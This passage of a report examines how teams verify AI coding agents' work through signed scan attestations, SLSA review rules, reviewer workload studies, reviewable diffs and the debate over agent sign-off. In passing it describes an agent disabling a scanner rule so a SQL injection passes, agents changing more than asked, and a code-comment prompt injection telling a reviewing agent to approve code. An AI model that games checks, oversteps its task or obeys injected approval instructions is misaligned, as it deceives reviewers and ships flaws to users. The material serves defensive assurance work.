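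In tests on public repositories, this method required repeating 8% to 82% of the checks that would have become stale if every edit invalidated everything. The range is wide because some repositories have a central module that almost everything imports. A simpler method that considered only a module's own files missed 23% to 68% of the checks that needed repeating. The tool finds dependencies by reading import statements, so it would probably miss a dependency between two modules that share only a database table. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that current, signed evidence can still be insufficient, for example if a reviewer accepted weak tests.

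Manji's remedies are mostly untested. Of the eight items on the checklist, only the one about reading the named check was in place during the study. Three days after the study period ended, agents were still using the lead's account and the stack branches were still unprotected.

### A signed statement about a scan

Bashi had to assemble its evidence from GitHub's records, transcripts and a log that agents helped write. With attestations, a team can record the important facts in one signed statement as they happen. in-toto, an open-source framework, provides a common format for such statements, although it is still under development. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* divides a statement into a subject, identified by a hash, and a predicate, which contains the claims about it.

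There is no standard predicate for SARIF files, according to the documentation of autogov, an attestation tool that defines its own. The one in Witness' *sarif* (2024) contains the report, its file name and its hashes. For the shop's search endpoint, a team could write a statement like this, shown here with shortened hashes and without the field that gives the format version:

```json
{
  "subject": [
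    {
      "name": "shop",
      "digest": { "gitCommit": "4be1c07d..." }
    }
  ],
  "predicateType": "urn:example:code-scan:v1",
  "predicate": {
    "report": {
      "name": "results.sarif",
      "sha256": "71d0e2b9..."
    },
    "tool": { "name": "ExampleScan", "version": "4.2.0" },
    "configuration": {
      "name": "examplescan.yml",
      "sha256": "c5a8f316..."
    }
  }
}
```

The scan server signs the statement with a private key that no agent can read, and places the statement and signature together in an envelope. Before allowing the merge, the gate would:

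1. Verify the signature with the scan server's public key.
2. Compare the commit in the statement with the pull request's head revision.
3. Compute the hash of `results.sarif` and compare it with the one in the statement.
4. Compare the configuration's hash with that of the approved settings on the protected branch.
5. Read the SARIF file to check that the scan finished and found nothing at or above the threshold.

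If an agent turns off SQL001 in the settings, ExampleScan doesn't report the vulnerable query. The signature is valid, the commit is correct, and the report is unaltered. Only step 4 fails, because the settings file's hash differs from the approved one. If the approved settings also leave SQL001 off, all five steps pass and the injection vulnerability gets into the shop's code.

A signature shows where a statement came from and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the statement is true. It also doesn't show that the signer included every relevant fact (Kainan and Hershman, 2026, *Agentic process evidence*). A signature also can't prevent somebody from deleting a statement, so the gate has to treat a missing statement as a failure.

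GitHub can also generate signed attestations that record the workflow, repository and commit behind a piece of software. GitHub's *Artifact attestations* warns that they don't guarantee the software is secure and are useful only if somebody verifies them. It advises teams to sign releases but not frequent builds made only for testing, so a team that wants a statement for every scan may prefer another tool.

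Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog, propose a similar statement for agents' work. It links a commit to the logs of the sessions that affected it, and records the model, the tools and an accountable owner. With it, Bashi could have found which session worked on each change without searching through transcripts. It would not have settled who decided on the 71 approvals, because naming a reviewer is optional and the name is only the signer's claim. In their example, the owner and the reviewer are the same person. They don't report results from using the design.

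### What counts as a second person

SLSA, a framework of security levels for how organisations produce software, sets out what a record of review should establish. Version 1.2, announced in November 2025, added a four-level track for source code (SLSA, 2025). According to SLSA's *Source*, level 1 requires version control, and level 2 requires a preserved history with tamper-resistant records of each new revision. Level 3 requires the hosting service to enforce the organisation's rules continuously. At level 4, two trusted persons must agree to every change on a protected branch, including any edits made during review.

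Under these rules, if a revision enters a branch while a rule is off, the organisation has to restart its claim of continuous enforcement from a later revision. Although Bashi corrected its lapses in enforcement, it could claim continuity for its main branch only from about the start of October, when its perfect score begins.

Level 4 would be harder to reach. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so the 71 agent-submitted approvals can't show that a second person agreed. An engineer's account approved 185 merges, but an agent session had opened those pull requests through Manji's account. Two people agreed to those merges if the session counts as Manji, but the engineer is the only person on record if it counts as automation. The definitions don't cover an agent that works on a person's instructions under that person's name, and a team should settle this before it claims the level.

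SLSA also covers the case where one person controls several accounts and can use them to approve their own changes. It suggests stopping bots from contributing or reviewing, or requiring more human reviews when bots do either. It doesn't currently address a reviewer who approves changes without reading them.

Manji suggests that teams write down what a person's approval means. For the engineer who worked with review agents, approval meant checking the agents' findings and accepting the change, but not necessarily reading every line. If the shop adopted that definition, an auditor would know that approval of the search endpoint did not mean anyone had read line 44.

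## How people review agents' changes, and what findings and smaller diffs add

Many developers, like the engineer at Bashi, approve changes without necessarily reading every line. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When reviewing agents' code, 56% inspect diffs, 38% rely on tests or other automated checks, and 12% use another AI tool. Large or multi-file changes are hard to review for 55%, and 51% struggle to spot problems in code that looks plausible. Most (69%) agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents.

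These numbers are self-reported. Wu and colleagues recruited developers through LinkedIn, referrals and a paid survey site, and kept only 203 of 583 submissions, mostly because the others were submitted too quickly. The survey is good evidence of what reviewers find difficult, but it can't show how often they actually read a diff or how common any habit is among developers in general.

It also found that when agents asked for permission to run commands, read files and so on, 64% of respondents often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, not significantly different from the 67% among the rest. Reviewing the diff can't close this gap, because if an agent reads a password file while building the search endpoint, the diff looks the same as if it hadn't.

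### Measured workloads

Activity records support the complaint about workload. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, a company that tracks the work of engineering teams, to compare firms before and after they adopted coding agents with firms that adopted later or not at all. In the August version, which covers 718 firms, agents raised the number of pull requests by 23%. *SonarQube Cuts PR Review Load Slowed by AI Agents* (Cross, 2026) reports that the time from pull request to merge rose by 49% and that formal requests for changes nearly doubled from 13%.

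Chen and Stratton updated the paper on 14 November. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports the new estimates, from 655 firms: 35.7% more pull requests, 56.1% more time from submission to approval, and 38.6% more comments per change. Cross attributes the 49% figure to this update, but it is probably the older estimate, because it appears next to the August figures for code and pull requests.

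The design can estimate how adopting agents affects review at an average firm in the data, if early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar paths. That seems plausible, since legal approval and pilots take longer at some firms than at others. But these firms pay for engineering analytics and may be better organised than most. Timestamps also don't measure how long anyone spent reading. The extra comments and change requests do suggest that reviewers found things to object to, and bug reports per developer didn't change significantly.

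He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a single software company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of merged pull requests per engineer. Their data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the target, but only in the tenth month. Total pull requests had by then grown 3.1 times but the pool of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load had doubled. Review changed as follows:

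| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |

Reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, but pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8, so the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly.

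The strongest evidence in He and colleagues' study concerns output, because it compares each developer's output before and after adoption. The review figures describe one company over time. That company was also installing AI reviewers and, towards the end, approving some changes automatically, so nobody can separate the effect of agents from the effect of these decisions. Reverts are also a coarse measure of quality. If a change made the search endpoint show customers each other's orders, nobody would revert it until somebody noticed the problem. They conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

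Discussion increased at the Jellyfish firms but decreased at He's company. This is probably because He's company handled much of the extra work without people, while people still do most of the reviewing at the Jellyfish firms, even though 79.1% of those firms have AI review tools. Woodruff had written that most teams respond to the increased volume of changes by rubber-stamping them, but withdrew the claim after reading the update.

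The evidence from open-source projects is harder to interpret. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to roughly the human rate of 14% by early 2026. But in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Agents' changes therefore get more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. *On Autopilot?* (2026) counted only outside reviews and comments, and found none on 79.0% of the merged pull requests that people had made with AI.

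Pooling data across projects can also mislead. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI and reports a median gap of 8.1 percentage points between the human review rates of other pull requests and AI ones. The gap disappears with weighting by contributor. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests take lies between repositories, even after accounting for the agent and the change. A team that wants to know whether its reviewers are coping should probably measure them instead of relying on industry averages.

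It may get harder to study how people review agents' changes. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) describes tools in which developers review a change inside their conversation with the agent. The pull request, if there is one, then has no record of the review.

### What makes a diff reviewable

If reviewers' time is scarce, one remedy is to have agents produce changes that are quicker to review, starting with smaller ones. After the mandate at He's company, the median AI-authored pull request changed 66 lines, compared with 41 for the others. However, when He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and controlled for size, AI-authored changes still took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. The comparison isn't randomised, but it suggests that smaller diffs would remove only part of the delay.

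The number of lines also ignores where they are. Agarwal and colleagues point to older research in which a change's dispersion and presentation affect reviewers too. One measure of dispersion is change entropy. If *pᵢ* is the share of the changed lines that are in file *i*, then:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A 60-line change in one file has an entropy of 0. If the agent spreads the lines evenly over six files, the entropy rises to 2.6, and the reviewer has six contexts to understand. If 55 lines are in one file and each of the other five files has one, the entropy is only 0.6. That change could be the most dangerous of the three if the five single lines are calls that each need a different argument. Entropy is useful for sorting a review queue, but a low value doesn't mean a change is safe to skim.

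**A change with one purpose is easier to review and undo.** Suppose the agent adds the search endpoint but also renames a variable and reformats the whole file. The reviewer has to find the six lines that matter among 90, and switch between checking that the new code is right and checking that the old code still does what it did. Reverting the endpoint also brings back the old formatting. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% of developers had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had asked for.

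**Mechanical edits in separate commits.** If the agent puts reformatting in a separate commit, together with the command that produced it, nobody has to read the diff. A server can check out the previous commit, run the same version of the formatter with the approved settings, and compare the result with the agent's commit. If the files match byte for byte, the formatter made the whole change. Few kinds of re-runnable evidence take less work to produce. This check works only for edits that a deterministic tool made. If the agent renamed a variable by rewriting the file itself, the server has no command to repeat.

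**Stacked changes.** The agent could also deliver the search feature as three pull requests, each building on the last. The first adds a helper function that returns only one customer's orders, with a test that uses two customers. The second adds the endpoint, which gets its orders from the helper, and the third adds the search box to the page. A reviewer of the second pull request can concentrate on the search, because the privacy rule is already in the helper. But somebody still has to check that the endpoint calls the helper, and every branch in the stack needs the merge gate, as Bashi's eight-part redesign showed. Splitting a change by line count alone is worse than not splitting it, because half a function is harder to judge than a whole one.

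**Structural diffs.** Git compares lines, so a change of layout can bury a change of behaviour:

```diff
-    return send_receipt(customer.email, order.total, currency="GBP")
+    return send_receipt(
+        customer.email,
+        order.subtotal,
+        currency="GBP",
+    )
```

The diff has one deleted line and five new ones. Git's option to ignore whitespace doesn't help, because the line breaks have moved. A structural diff tool, such as the open-source Difftastic, parses both versions into trees, matches the parts that are the same, and shows the rest. Here the rest is essentially one edit, from `total` to `subtotal`, so the receipt may now leave out the delivery charge.

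Such a tool needs a parser for each language, and it can't detect structure that the language itself doesn't have. The query in the search endpoint is just a string in Python. If an agent drops `owner = ?` from it, the tool can report that the string changed, but not that the edit removed a condition on who may see the orders.

The evidence for these practices is uneven. Field data from agents' pull requests covers size, but no known trial has tested single-purpose changes, stacks or structural diffs on agents' work. The case for those three rests on reasoning, older research about human changes, and developers' complaints. They take little enough effort that a team needn't wait for a trial, particularly because an agent will split its work again when asked.

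### Findings beside the code

Where a finding appears can affect whether anyone acts on it. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) describes two deployments of Infer, an analyser that Tang and colleagues also included in their comparison. Facebook first ran Infer on whole codebases in batches and gave developers lists of findings, but developers fixed almost none of them. When it ran the same analysis on each proposed change and posted the findings as review comments, developers fixed more than 70%. At that point the author of the change still has the code in mind, and nobody has to work out who should fix the problem. The comparison wasn't controlled, though. Findings in old code include problems that have done no visible harm for years, and developers can have good reasons to leave those alone.

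Google's Tricorder, from the same period, also shows findings in code review. A reviewer can click "Please fix" on a finding, and a developer can click "Not useful" to tell the check's maintainers that it is wasting time. Google aimed to keep "effective false positives", meaning findings on which developers chose to take no action, below 10%. A correct warning that everyone ignores therefore counts against the check.

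Part of this lesson may no longer apply, because an agent doesn't lose focus when given a list of findings, and Wynter's agents repaired most of the violations they received. Where a finding appears now matters mainly for the reviewer. In the search endpoint, a finding on line 45 with its three-step route takes the reviewer straight to the dangerous query, but it might also suggest that the other lines are fine. In Wynter's experiment, Haiku fixed the one reported call and left three broken ones, and a tired reviewer could easily make the same mistake.

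We don't yet know whether a passing check makes reviewers less careful. The nearest evidence is *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, in which Awan (2026) tested for automation complacency, the tendency to watch a machine less closely once it seems reliable. Awan followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived, and their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. Reviews by 228 developers in repositories without agents changed in the same way, so Awan attributes the decline to wider changes in software development.

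Without the control group, this would have looked like proof of complacency. The study doesn't show whether passing checks make reviewers complacent, because it compared repositories with and without agents, not reviews with and without a passing check. Both groups may have had many passing checks. Agarwal and colleagues also cite research by Yu and others in which individual reviewers of agents' changes approved more and commented less over time.

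The direct experiment would be simple: give reviewers changes with planted flaws that the scanner misses, show the passing check to half of them at random, and count how many flaws each half finds. Until somebody runs it, a calculation at least shows when to worry. Take the 1,000 changes from the earlier scanner example, 50 of them flawed. A scanner detects a share *d* of the flaws, the team repairs those, and a reviewer catches a share *r* of what remains:

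flaws that reach the shop = 50 × (1 − d) × (1 − r)

A reviewer who catches half of the flaws without any scanner lets 25 through. With a scanner, the result depends on how much care the reviewer still takes:

| Reviewer catches | Scanner detects 60% | Scanner detects 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as before | 10 | 20 |
| 20% | 16 | 32 |
| None | 20 | 40 |

With the better scanner, the shop catches more flaws than it would without one, even if the reviewer stops reading. With the weaker scanner, it catches fewer than it would without one if the reviewer's share falls below 37.5%. The weaker scanner's 20% detection rate is close to that of CodeQL's 2026 release on Tang and colleagues' C and C++ code, so a team with a scanner of that quality has good reason to care whether a passing scan makes reviewers less careful. The calculation assumes that the reviewer and the scanner miss flaws independently,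 but in practice the scanner probably catches the easy ones.

### An evidence summary for the search endpoint

One way to use a passing check without overselling it is to say exactly what it tested. The page below does this for the repaired search endpoint. Every item is either settled by a tool or left to the reviewer, and the reviewer's items come first so that a long list of passes doesn't hide them. The revision, hashes and results are invented.

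> **Request:** Customers can search their own past orders.
>
> **Change:** Revision `9a27f3e1` adds 6 lines to `shop/orders.py` and 3 tests. It edits no existing tests.
>
> **Earlier attempt:** On `4be1c07d`, ExampleScan reported SQL001 at line 45 because search text from line 43 entered the query on line 44. The agent replaced the pasted text with query parameters.

| Question | Evidence | Status |
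|---|---|---|
| May staff who log in as a customer use this search? | The request doesn't mention it | Left to the reviewer |
| What should a visitor who isn't logged in see? | No test covers it | Left to the reviewer |
| Should an empty search return every order the customer has? | It does at present | Left to the reviewer |
| Do the new tests check the right things? | `tests/test_search.py`, 31 lines | Left to the reviewer |
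| Is the search fast enough for a customer with thousands of orders? | No measurement | Left to the reviewer |
| Does the project build, and do the existing tests pass? | Server log for `9a27f3e1` | Settled by a tool |
| Does a search for "kettle" return the kettle order? | New test 1 passes | Settled by a tool |
| Does `' OR 1=1 --` return anyone else's orders? | New test 2 passes | Settled by a tool |
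| With two customers and one order each, does either see the other's? | New test 3 passes | Settled by a tool |
| Does SQL001 report anything in this revision? | SARIF file: scan completed, rule on, approved settings, no findings | Settled by a tool |
| Did the agent add any suppressions? | Comparison with the main branch: none | Settled by a tool |

The wording of the questions matters most. The page doesn't include "Is the endpoint secure?" because none of its tools can determine that. It also has no overall score or tick, because six settled items and five open ones don't amount to a pass.

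The server should fill in the lower half from its own records. The agent can suggest questions for the upper half, based on the decisions it made without instructions. A person on the team should also be able to add standing questions for sensitive paths, such as who may see the data, because an agent that fails to identify orders as private won't suggest that question.

This fits what developers say they want. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 63% of developers compare an agent's output with the requirements, which is why the request is at the top. One respondent wanted the agent to test its work and "clearly explain what it changed before asking me to approve it". Awan found that pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer after developers began working with agents. A longer description isn't necessarily more helpful, and a reviewer who has to read two pages of confident prose before the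 diff may be worse off. Whether a page like this one improves reviews is untested, but the experiment with planted flaws would work for it too.

### The case for ending mandatory human review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents should also take over most of the reviewer's work, and gives three reasons. First, agents can serve every goal of code review at lower cost than people. Monperrus lists these goals as finding defects, enforcing standards, passing on knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. Second, requiring people to review code that agents write is a "dead end". Reviewers provide little assurance because they approve code that looks right and passes the tests, and the review queue grows as coding gets faster. Third, developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their hours on review, while the number of defects that only a person would catch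 keeps shrinking.

Monperrus proposes replacing human approval with a structured sign-off by an independent agent, including test coverage, security results and reasoning traces in formats such as JSON and SARIF. People would still decide on high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. Practice is already moving this way. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey, sponsored by an AI review vendor, in which 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote.

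The strongest point is about scale. The load on each reviewer doubled at He's company. Woodruff reports on a five-year simulation by Chen and Stratton in which software output grows 57.8% by 2031 if review stays at its current pace, and 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding does.

The claim that human review gives no real assurance is weaker. Monperrus supports it with a 2015 paper, which can't have studied reviews of agents' code. The Jellyfish data are evidence against it, since they show more comments and more requests for changes after agents arrive. Reviewers who approved everything without checking wouldn't request changes. Woodruff attributes the bottleneck to reviewers catching problems and sending changes back, though that may be too generous, since part of the delay is waiting.

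The evidence that agents can review code is also indirect. Much of it is scores on SWE-bench, which measures whether agents can fix bugs, not whether they notice them in someone else's change. *The End of Code Review?* (2026), a blog post on the dispute, cites a benchmark from March in which review agents together handled only about 40% of real review tasks. Models have improved since then, so the number is probably out of date, but it was current when Monperrus declared the threshold crossed. Monperrus also calls agents' reviews "deterministic", but language models generally aren't, and putting their verdict in a SARIF file makes it easy to parse but doesn't make it more repeatable.

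Monperrus answers several objections. A single agent may miss a defect and approve the change anyway, so Monperrus proposes requiring several independent agents to agree before a sign-off and training reviewing agents to say when they don't know. A reviewing model may also share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code, so Monperrus would give the security sign-off to models that specialise in security. Monperrus concedes that there is no complete defence against prompt injection, such as an instruction in a code comment telling the reviewing agent to approve the code. Monperrus would address architecture in design documents, and ethical questions in requirements and monitoring.

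Others have replied in different ways. *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review* accepts that agents can take over the line-by-line search for defects but holds that review is still necessary. *Agentic Code Review* (2026) argues that deciding whether to trust code is now the hard part of engineering, and that a solo developer with no users needs a different answer from a team with a ten-year-old application. Latent Space's *How to Kill the Code Review* also calls for an end to human review, but it describes a second agent as having "the same blind spots", which weakens the case for the independent sign-off that Monperrus proposes instead. Aviator's *I said code review was dead. Here's what I got wrong* proposes moving people's effort to a written specification that product owners and engineers draft together and automated checks enforce.

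The dispute is narrower than the titles suggest. Monperrus leaves to people any change "whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given access to". The rule that customers may see only their own orders is such a requirement if nobody has written it down. But the proposal relies largely on agents to flag uncertainty or high risk, and an agent that hasn't been given the rule would approve the leaking endpoint without flagging it. So people have to decide in advance which changes they must review, for instance by setting path limits like those for Copilot's approvals. Writing the rule down, as Aviator suggests, would let agents approve more changes later.

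If people review fewer changes, they may also gradually lose the knowledge they need to review well. Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. Much of that knowledge comes from reviewing. Monperrus expects agents to write explanations and recommends pair programming and mentoring for what they can't pass on. If that doesn't work, a team that keeps only the high-risk reviews for people may find in two years that nobody there can do them.

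Agent sign-off seems reasonable now for help pages, dependency updates and other changes that are easy to undo, provided that the team checks it. The team could have someone carefully read a random sample of the changes that only agents approved. If the reader finds no serious flaw in *n* changes, the true rate of serious flaws is below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence. That limit is 5% for 60 changes, which is still high, and 1% for 300. The limits are somewhat optimistic because the reader can miss flaws. A team that merges 1,000 such changes a month would reach 300 in that time by reading ten a day.
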